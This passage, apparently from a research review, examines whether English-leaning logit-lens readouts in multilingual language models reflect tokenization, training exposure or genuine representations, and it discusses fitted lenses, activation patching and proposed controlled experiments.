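Availability also can't explain why Chinese behaves differently across tasks. The translation and cloze tasks use the same Chinese words and vocabulary as the repetition task, and English clearly leads in both. Wendler and colleagues describe repetition as purely syntactic and the other two tasks as semantic, so copying may depend less on the stage at which concepts lie close to English words. They suggest that English still appears first for most languages in the repetition task because the model has to identify the task as copying, which happens only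 in the English-leaning concept space.

A comparison within one language would be a better test. The German list, for example, contains many single-token words and many split ones. If having a single token matters, English should lead German by more on the split words. The published curves combine the two groups, but a researcher could separate them using the released data and code. Even then, a difference could come from how often the model saw each word in training, because a word usually gets its own token by being frequent.

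### When each word has its own token

English's lead in the Chinese translation and cloze tasks can't be due to more English words having their own token, because every word in those tasks has one. First-token matching could contribute to the lead, because it counts more word pieces as matches for English words than for Chinese ones.

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* also largely removes multiplicity, by comparing one Chinese token with one English token. It gave Llama-3 the beginnings of 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia and, at each layer, compared the probability of the Chinese token that came next with that of the first token of its English translation. In the early layers, neither token was more probable than chance. After layer 17, the English token was much more probable than the Chinese one, and it remained more probable until layer 31.

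The Chinese token comes from the tokenized text, so it must be in the vocabulary, and the test counts one token for each language. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because the English token may be only the start of a word and so can collect probability from other words that begin the same way. The Chinese token may also be part of a word and hard to translate by itself.

The remaining explanations are exposure and a real leaning towards English in the hidden state. A large amount of English training text could produce either, because it affects both the rows of the unembedding matrix and the layers that produce the hidden state.

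Arithmetic gives a rough test of whether token frequency alone can explain logit-lens readouts. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* gave Llama-3 unfinished equations such as "8=5+" and compared the probability of the next digit with that of the English word for the same number. Over 1,123 equations, the two probabilities were similar until about layer 25, after which the digit was more probable. Digits are probably more frequent than number words in training text, especially after a plus sign, so if frequency alone determined how well a token's unembedding row fits the hidden state, the digit should become more probable much earlier.

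This may be because digits also appear in dates, prices and computer code, where the quantity often matters little. The row for "three" may therefore represent the number more consistently than the row for "3". If so, exposure depends on both how often a token occurs and how consistently it expresses one meaning. A Chinese character that appears in many different words would then be at a disadvantage even in a model trained on plenty of Chinese.

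Middle-layer states may also favour English words in general. For German-to-Chinese translation in Llama-2-70B, Wendler and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of hidden states and answer tokens. The distance between a state and a token was the negative logarithm of the token's probability under the lens. The English and Chinese answers formed separate clusters, and the hidden states passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

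They take this to suggest that a state gives high probability to a whole language as well as to the correct word. A better match between "flower" and the concept of a flower wouldn't explain that, because "book" fits that concept no better than 书 (Chinese for "book") does. Either the states contain something specific to English, or English rows tend to score higher whatever the concept. We can't tell which from a two-dimensional map of an 8,192-dimensional space.

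Steering experiments provide evidence about the layers without reading token probabilities from a middle layer. Schut and colleagues calculated a topic vector by subtracting the hidden states for one set of sentences from those for another, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate. They then added this vector to the model's hidden state while it wrote:

h ← h + γv,

where v is the topic vector and γ sets its strength. The steering succeeded if the model wrote a sentence containing the target word without becoming incoherent. Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the output language, even when the output was not English.

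Better-trained English rows can't directly produce this result, because the model wrote its answers in other languages. The result therefore suggests that the layers themselves handle topics in a form closer to English. Tokenization could still contribute, since topic words take more tokens in the other languages, which might make the vectors from those sentences less precise.

### How much a missing token costs

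Estimating the causal effect of availability requires words that are equally frequent but differ in whether they have a token. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, found such words by using the order in which a tokenizer adds entries. With a limit of 32,000, for example, the candidate ranked 31,990th gets a token and the one ranked 32,010th doesn't, although the two are almost equally common. Under this method, called regression discontinuity, if probability drops suddenly at the limit, the missing token is the likely cause.

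The researchers built a ranked list of 320,000 entries and cut it off at about 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000. They trained small Llama-style models from scratch with these vocabularies and measured the average log-probability of each string in new text. When a string had no token, they multiplied the probabilities of its pieces, as in product scoring. They then fitted a line with a jump at the limit to about 5,000 strings around it:

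average log-probability = a + b × rank + ψ × (1 if the string has a token, 0 if not).

The jump, ψ, is the estimated effect of having a token. In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000, strings at the limit had an average log-probability of −7.72 with a token and −10.60 without one. This is a difference of 2.88, so having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7.

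In theory, a perfect model would show no effect, because the probability of a piece of text shouldn't depend on how the tokenizer splits it. An untrained model shows a large effect. If each of 32,000 tokens is equally likely, a two-token word is 32,000 times less probable than a one-token word, a difference of 10.4 in log-probability. In the smallest model, the effect fell sharply during the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew. The effect was about as large at 850 million parameters as at 340 million, so making models larger may not remove it.

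Lesci and colleagues compare strings within one model, so differences in training text between models can't explain the result. They suggest that the effect may make models less likely to produce languages whose words take more tokens. But their models are English-only and much smaller than Llama-2, and they measured final predictions, not middle layers.

If the factor of 2.7 applied in a middle layer, it could account for all of a small English lead but only part of a large one. If product scoring made an English word 20 times as probable as a split Japanese word, correcting for the missing token would reduce the ratio to about seven. The factor could be larger for a word cut into six bytes, because the 2.7 comes from strings just past the limit, most of which split into only two pieces. With first-token matching, the correction could be smaller or even go in the opposite direction, because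 that method ignores the probabilities of the later pieces.

### Comparing models

Larger vocabularies have reduced the availability problem for Chinese, but many other languages still have it. In *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025) ran a tokenizer used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,012 parallel sentences in about 200 languages. Sentences averaged 50.2 tokens in Latin-script languages, 56.8 in simplified Chinese, 334.0 in the Odia script of eastern India, and 357.2 in the Burmese script. The Latin average includes many languages with little text online, so the figure for English alone is probably lower.

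Qwen3's newer tokenizer shows a similar gap. According to *Defragmenting Language Models*, it needs more than four times as many tokens for Hindi as for English and about ten times as many for Odia. A language's script predicts the number of tokens better than the amount of text available in that language does. For example, Qwen3 officially supports Odia but not Amharic, yet its tokenizer splits Odia into much smaller pieces.

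Comparing Odia with Amharic could help distinguish the availability explanation from the exposure explanation. If availability is the cause, English's lead should be larger for Odia, because its words are split into more tokens. The lead should be larger for Amharic if exposure is the cause, assuming that Qwen3's training text contained less Amharic than Odia. Neither language uses the Latin alphabet, so letters shared with English wouldn't distort the comparison.

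Comparisons between models suggest that token granularity isn't the main cause of English readouts. Schut and colleagues counted the tokens in their test words and separately measured how often an English equivalent appeared in the layers while a model wrote Mandarin.

| Model | Main training languages | Tokens per English word | Tokens per Mandarin word | Mandarin words with an English match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
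| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 1.31 | 3.52 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 1.39 | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 1.31 | 1.47 | 41% |

Gemma and Aya use about the same number of tokens per Mandarin word, yet they differ the most in their share of English matches. Mixtral uses two and a half times as many tokens per Mandarin word as Gemma, but its share of English matches is almost the same. The number of training languages, by contrast, correctly predicts how all four models rank by share of English matches.

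Schut and colleagues also suggest that larger models may rely less on English, but this doesn't explain why Aya has a lower share of English matches than Llama, which has twice as many parameters. Four models are too few to rule out a smaller effect of the tokenizer, and without Gemma, the share does rise with the number of tokens per Mandarin word.

How matches were counted could also affect the ranking. GPT-4o looked for the closest English word in a list decoded from the layers. If the list combined the readings for all of a word's tokens, Mixtral had more chances to produce an English match because it splits words into more tokens.

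Trinley and colleagues compared smaller models on 54 translation tasks. They plotted each language's probability across the layers and compared the areas under the curves. Aya-23-8B differed significantly from Llama-3.1-8B for 8 of the 13 languages. More languages appeared in Aya's middle layers, but English still had the highest probability. In a third model, Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, Chinese dominated most layers. But all three published example curves are for translation from English into Chinese. The English word is already in the prompt, so its appearance in the middle layers may reflect the source text rather than the use of English as an intermediate language.

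Their comparison of tasks is more informative about the tokenizer. Being the output language significantly changed a language's probability for 12 of the 13 languages, while being the input language did so for only 7. A model's vocabulary and unembedding matrix are the same in every task, so they can't explain these changes by themselves.

The logit lens also does not automatically favour English. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* added up the probability that each layer gave to each language's tokens. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers leaned towards Chinese even on English text. The multilingual model BLOOM had no clear latent language, and its top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. But the plain logit lens is known to work badly on BLOOM, so this result may be a failure of the method.

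### Why existing models can't separate vocabulary from training text

Chinese-LLaMA-2's developers added Chinese tokens to Llama-2's vocabulary and also trained the model further on Chinese text. Either change could have made Chinese more prominent in the middle layers.

Zhong and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with the Japanese-trained models Swallow and LLM-jp has the same weakness, because the three models differ in both vocabulary and training text. This problem is hard to avoid with existing models, because developers who want a model to be better at Japanese usually add both Japanese text and Japanese tokens.

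Comparing German and Japanese in Llama-2 partly gets around this problem, because the developers seem to have built the tokenizer from a different mixture of text than they used to train the model. The two languages had similarly small shares of the model's training text, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that German had a far larger share of the tokenizer's text. If availability matters, English should lead Japanese by more than it leads German. But German is much closer to English in its alphabet and vocabulary, so even a large difference would be hard to interpret.

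### Same text, different vocabulary

A controlled experiment would train several models that differ only in vocabulary or only in training text. One vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could come from text that is 90% English and 10% Chinese, and another of the same size from an equal mixture. The training text could have the same two compositions. Combining them gives four models:

| | English-heavy training text | Balanced training text |
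|---|---|---|
| **English-heavy vocabulary** | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| **Balanced vocabulary** | Model 3 | Model 4 |

Models 1 and 3 are trained on the same text with different vocabularies, as are models 2 and 4. The difference within each pair measures the effect of the vocabulary, and the difference between models 1 and 2, or between models 3 and 4, measures the effect of the text.

The test words should include Chinese words that are single tokens in both vocabularies and Chinese words that only the English-heavy vocabulary splits. Their English translations should be single tokens in both. If having a single token for the Chinese word matters, switching to the balanced vocabulary should reduce the English lead mainly for the words that only the English-heavy vocabulary splits. Scoring every word twice, once with all its matching tokens and once with a single token per language, would show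 the effect of counting several tokens for the same word.

The models should also be trained on the same amount of text, not the same number of tokens. The English-heavy vocabulary splits Chinese into more tokens, so with a fixed number of tokens, the model using it would be trained on less Chinese text. The models would then again differ in both vocabulary and training text.

An easier option is to apply Lesci and colleagues' method to the middle layers of a single bilingual model. At each layer, a researcher would compare Chinese words just inside the vocabulary limit with those just outside it. This requires knowing which entries the tokenizer would have added next. Developers rarely publish that, which is why Lesci and colleagues trained their own models.

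The option that takes the least compute is to give split words new output rows in an existing model, as Kaplan and colleagues did. *Defragmenting Language Models* extends their method to parts of words and leaves the model's layers unchanged. For a logit-lens test, a researcher could keep the original prompt tokens and embeddings and add only the new output rows. Adding them would leave the middle-layer states identical, so any change in the readout would come from the new rows.

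Hindi and Odia would be good languages to test because Qwen3 splits their words into small pieces. If a new token for an Odia word became more probable than the English word in the middle layers, the lack of that token would be a likely cause of English's earlier advantage. If the English word remained more probable, the cause would remain unclear, because the new token would have had far less training than the English one.

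## Checks that do not depend on a chosen word list

Giving an Odia word its own output row would make the test fairer for that word, but a researcher would still have to choose the word and its English counterpart. Some studies avoid this choice by adding up the probability of groups of tokens, fitting a lens to ordinary text, copying hidden states between prompts, or comparing the same sentence in two alphabets. Tokens still affect all of these checks, though in different ways.

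### Adding up scripts and function words

*Language Defaults Before Content* applies the plain logit lens to the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4B as it translates whole sentences. It takes measurements at the last position of the prompt, just before the translation begins. One measurement sums over all tokens in a script, such as Chinese characters or Cyrillic letters. Another sums over function words (grammatical words such as "the") that belong only to English. Neither sum needs a list of correct answers, so a missing synonym or a wrong translation can't distort it.

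| Translation | Tokens counted | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| English to Nynorsk | all Latin-script tokens | about 0.50 up to layer 15, 0.81 at layer 17, 0.94 at layer 19 |
| English to Nynorsk | English function words | 0.012 at layer 16, 0.47 at layer 22, 0.03 at layer 33 |
| English to Russian | all Cyrillic tokens | 0.05 to 0.10 up to layer 23, 0.38 at layer 24, 0.97 at layer 33 |

Nynorsk is one of the two written standards of Norwegian. In translations from English to Chinese, the total for Chinese characters also starts to rise at layer 24.

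The total probability of a script's tokens depends partly on how many tokens the script has, which is probably why Latin script already has half the probability before layer 16. Changes between layers are more informative because the same tokens are counted at every layer, so their number can't explain why the Latin total almost doubles between layers 15 and 19. But the Latin total includes Nynorsk and romanised words as well as English ones.

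The function-word sum is more specific. English has at most a few hundred function words, and Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so multiplicity can't explain why these words get almost half the probability at layer 22. Training may still give their unembedding rows an advantage, because "the" and "of" are among the most frequent words in English text. But if those rows scored highly for every hidden state, their total probability would not be as low as 0.012 at layer 16.

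A more serious problem is that these translations all start from English. The English function words could come from the source sentence in the prompt, so the model might have no English stage when it translates between two other languages. Repeating the sum for translations from Chinese into Nynorsk would test this.

The result also seems to conflict with Schut and colleagues' finding that determiners and prepositions seldom had an English match in two larger models. This may be because Schut and colleagues looked at every word of a sentence, while this sum covers only the position before the first word, and English sentences often begin with "The" or "In".

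A sum over Chinese characters could miss some of the probability of Chinese, because it would normally leave out byte tokens for lead bytes such as E5. In Llama-2, which often splits Chinese characters into bytes, this could make Chinese seem to appear much later than it does. The effect is probably small in Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is eight times as large as Llama-2's. Every Russian letter has its own token, yet the Cyrillic total also stays low until layer 24, so missing bytes are unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese rises so late. A researcher could settle this by reporting the total for the six lead bytes E4 to E9 separately.

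### Lenses fitted on text

Unlike the plain logit lens, some lenses transform the hidden state before the unembedding step, using parameters estimated from a body of text. The tuned lens, for example, multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds a vector b, which *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes as a learned affine map. Each layer has its own A and b, trained to make the lens output match the model's final output as closely as possible.

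The tuned lens's training goal makes it a poor tool for finding an intermediate language. If the model is about to write 花, the training rewards a lens that gives 花 a high probability at every layer, including layers where the plain lens shows "flower". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of error in tests with unspoken intermediate steps, where the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the answer.

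They proposed the Jacobian lens instead. It is based on how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ would change the final-layer state at the same position and at later ones. For a single text, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes these effects. The lens averages this matrix over many texts and positions:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

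P(token w) ∝ exp(u_w · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and u_w is the unembedding row of token w. The plain logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the state unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts from text similar to a model's training data. Their lens and the plain one agree closely in the last several layers. Further back, the Jacobian lens gives readable words at depths where the plain lens doesn't, but its output is still mostly noise in the first third of the model.

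They also tested whether the part of a hidden state that the lens reads affects the model's answers. They split the vector for a concept, such as a sport, into a combination of 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Replacing it with another concept's token part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder instead. So a lens can miss most of a hidden state and still read a part that affects the answers. However, they asked the model to name the concept, and token directions should matter most in that task.

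### How the fitting text changes the answer

A Jacobian lens could give an English readout because of the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* tests this by fitting one lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese web texts, then applying both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. It also fits a second lens in each language on different texts, to measure how much readouts vary when the language stays the same. The table shows how often two lenses gave different top tokens for Ministral-3-8B.

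| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The results depended on the language of the texts but hardly on which texts in that language were used. On Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51–80% of prompts, depending on the layer, and using 300 texts instead of 100 barely changed these rates. English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts, so lenses can disagree even when their languages share a script.

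Two different top tokens can belong to the same language, so these percentages overstate how often the apparent language changes. A more direct measure is the most frequent script among the top tokens across layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most frequent script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This disagreement was less common with 300 texts per lens, so small samples may have contributed to it.

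A simplified example suggests why the text used to fit a lens matters. Suppose a hidden state represents the city of London without favouring any language, and later layers convert this into the city's name in the language of the text. In an English text, strengthening the concept by one unit raises the score of "London" by 1.0 and that of 伦敦 by 0.1. In a Chinese text, these increases are swapped.

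| Text used to fit the lens | Average effect on "London" | Average effect on 伦敦 |
|---|---|---|
| All English | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| All Chinese | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 90% English, 10% Chinese | 0.91 | 0.19 |

The same neutral state gives "London" with the first lens and 伦敦 with the second, as in the Qwen example. The third row is the most worrying for research on latent languages, because a mixture that resembles ordinary training text would give an English readout from a state that contains no English.

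Theoretical work on the Jacobian lens also implies that it depends on the fitting text. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if hidden states followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would be the slope of the best linear prediction of later final-layer states:

J = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where h is the hidden state and y is the average final-layer state from that position onwards. Both covariances depend on the texts. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from normally distributed. In their account, averaging favours directions whose effect is large, steady from one position to the next, and similar across texts. In an all-English corpus, a direction that leads to "London" would have a similar effect in every text. In a mixed corpus it would lead to "London" in some texts and 伦敦 in others, so its effect would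 be less consistent.

However, the Jacobian lens doesn't always favour English. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reproduces the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and reports preliminary evidence that Chinese characters for "what does this mean" appear in the lens output when the model processes ambiguous sentences.

### Features shared by two languages' tokens

*Sparse Readout Prism* also looks for what two different top tokens have in common. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of vectors, called features, and rebuilds each row of the unembedding matrix as a sum of a few of them. The rows for "London" and 伦敦 can therefore share a feature. Each feature's contribution to a token's score is a simple product, and the contributions add up to the score, apart from a shared offset and a small error.

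In the London example, the same feature contributes most to both tokens' scores. When the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens, the same feature contributed most to both scores in 44% of cases on Qwen and 60–61% on Ministral. In many of these disagreements, the two tokens are therefore probably names for the same thing, and the lens gives better evidence about the concept than about the language.

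This method still needs a suitable row for each word. If the tokenizer splits a city's name into characters, the row for the first character may share little with the row for the English name. The Jacobian lens itself has the same limitation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B has to infer "black hole" before answering "event horizon". At layer 24, the lens ranks "black" eighth among all tokens but has no entry for "black hole".

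To solve this, they have the model complete promising first tokens into whole phrases. They put each phrase in a short prompt, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and take the phrase's vector from the hidden states over that sentence. They can then compare this vector with the original hidden state. They tested the method by artificially splitting 500 single-token words, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". Across five models, the vector for the split version was closest to the intact word's direction in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with 29.0–58.2% when using only the first piece's direction.

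A similar comparison could give 図書館 and "library" one score each, without adding output rows or multiplying probabilities. But the search for phrases starts from highly ranked first tokens, so it could easily miss a word that begins with an ambiguous byte. A researcher could supply the missing words, but that would mean choosing a word list again.

The plain logit lens is not fitted to any text, so the disagreement between lenses fitted on English and Chinese text applies to it only by analogy. However, its unembedding matrix was learned from mostly English text, which could favour English tokens in a similar way if the exposure explanation is right. Testing this requires models trained on different text, because refitting a lens does not change the matrix.

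### Copying hidden states between prompts

In activation patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and checks how the output changes. This shows what later layers do with the state, without applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer.

Dumas and colleagues used two translation prompts in Llama-2-7B. One asked for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. They copied the state at the last position of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

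| Layer copied | Answer that becomes most probable |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) |
| 16–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) |

Copying the state leaves the answer unchanged up to layer 11. From layer 12 it changes only the language, and from about layer 16 it changes the concept too. So the last position receives the output language before the concept.

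A second experiment changed the concept without changing the language. The researchers replaced the states at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through the final layer. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model translated the new concept into the original target language.

They then averaged the states for one concept over five source prompts, with the word in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. This made the correct Chinese word more probable than a state from a single prompt did. If each state tied the concept to its input language, the average should have been a confused mixture. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages gave no such improvement, so the benefit doesn't come simply from averaging out noise. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B showed the same improvement.

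Dumas and colleagues conclude that these models represent concepts independently of language. The experiment is evidence against representations tied to the input language, but it doesn't distinguish a language-neutral concept from an English one, because averaging would work just as well if the model turned all five words into the same English-like representation.

The experiment also depends on tokenization in two ways. The researchers score answers using sets of starting tokens, so the probability of libro may include other words that share a starting token. They also read the model's representation of each source word at the word's last token, which works only if the model has combined the pieces of a split word at that position. If it hasn't, the concept could appear to be tied to the word's language when it isn't.

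Another of their experiments avoids the scoring problem. They inserted the averaged states into a prompt asking for a definition and let the model write one in English, Chinese or French. A separate model compared the whole text with dictionary definitions of the concept. The generated definitions were about as good as those from ordinary prompts, or better, and averaging over several languages again helped slightly. But the concepts were all simple and easy to picture. The researchers did not test words such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no simple equivalent in many languages.

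*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2026) also finds that language and meaning can vary separately. Its method uses as few as 50 sentences to identify a small number of dimensions in the hidden state. Changing their values can switch the output language while preserving the meaning.

### When a request for English takes effect

*Language Defaults Before Content* applies patching to whole sentences. It pairs a translation prompt that Gemma-3-4B handles well with one that it handles badly, and copies the state at the last position of the good prompt into the bad one. In six of these pairs, the good prompt is for a translation into English and the bad one is for a translation into another language. None of the source texts in these six pairs are in English, so the model can't copy English words from them.

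The study scores each output against the correct English translation with chrF++, which measures matching characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100. Copying the state from layer 15 raised the score by 8.0 points, and copying it from layer 16 raised it by 28.5 points. A state from a prompt about a different sentence raised the score by almost the same amounts, 7.8 and 28.5 points. So the state copied at layer 16 carries the output language but no detectable information about the sentence. A state from the right sentence worked better than one from a different sentence only from layer 17 onward.

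Requests for most languages other than English took effect later, usually from layers 22 to 24, and less often. At best, copying switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 68–94% for English. The order was the same in two other models with different tokenizers:

| Model | Layers | English | Content | Other target language |
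|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The patching shows that a request for English takes effect earlier than a request for most other languages. The paper describes this as a default English signal followed by content and then the final language, but a signal present in every prompt would be in both runs, so copying it would change nothing. The evidence that English appears even when the model has to write Nynorsk comes from the function-word sum.

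Like requests for English, requests for other widely used languages in Latin script took effect early, at layers 15 to 17. Dumas and colleagues' Italian result, at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, fits this pattern.

The tokenizer could contribute to the difference, because the study changes the hidden state only while the model produces the first token. Starting with "The" makes an English continuation very likely, but many Swedish sentences can start with the same token as Nynorsk ones, which leaves the language open. Shared first tokens can't explain the late switch from Khmer to Chinese, because the two scripts have no characters in common.

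The logit lens did not settle whether middle-layer states contain something specific to English or English rows merely score higher. The patching also helps with this question. Adding one fixed vector, the average difference between the good and bad prompts' states, was enough to switch most outputs to English. The middle-layer states must therefore differ in a way that later layers use to choose English, regardless of how the English rows score there.

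### One language in two alphabets

Comparisons between languages usually vary the tokens, the grammar and the amount of training text at once. Serbian allows a narrower test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Converting a text this way changes its tokens without changing its wording or meaning.

In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 sets of sentences through five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each set had an original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Sparse autoencoders trained on hidden states identified the features active at each sentence's last token. The overlap between two sentences is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either.

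| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Original and paraphrase in the same Serbian script | 0.54 |
| Original and paraphrase in different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

On average, changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the wording, but this depended on model size. In the smallest model, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, below the 0.60 to 0.63 for paraphrases in one script. In models with at least 4 billion parameters, overlap was higher between scripts than between paraphrases, and it reached 0.65 between scripts in the largest model. As model size increased, the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the larger models also separated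 different meanings better.

Karne also checked whether tokenization could explain the result. The two versions of a sentence usually differed by only one or two tokens, and the difference in length had almost no correlation with the overlap (r = 0.055, p = 0.188). Karne concludes that this rules out tokenization, but the test covers only the number of tokens, not whether the tokenizer splits words at meaningful places or how often the model saw each token in training. The differences in length were also so small that a real effect would be hard to detect.

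The sample for this test is also smaller than it seems. A correlation of 0.055 with that p-value implies about 570 data points. The study has only 30 original sentences, so most of the points are probably the same sentence pairs measured again in different models and layers.

The high overlap still shows that the same sentence can activate similar features when it is represented by two different sets of tokens. Karne did not test whether these shared features affect what the model writes, and did not compare Serbian sentences with their English translations. The shared representation could therefore be neutral, Serbian or close to English.

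Applying the logit lens to both versions of the same prompt would connect this result to the English lead. If English led by more with the prompt and answer in Cyrillic than in Latin script, the language and meaning could not explain the difference. The cause would have to be the tokens, the alphabet that Latin-script Serbian shares with English, or how much text in each script the model saw in training.
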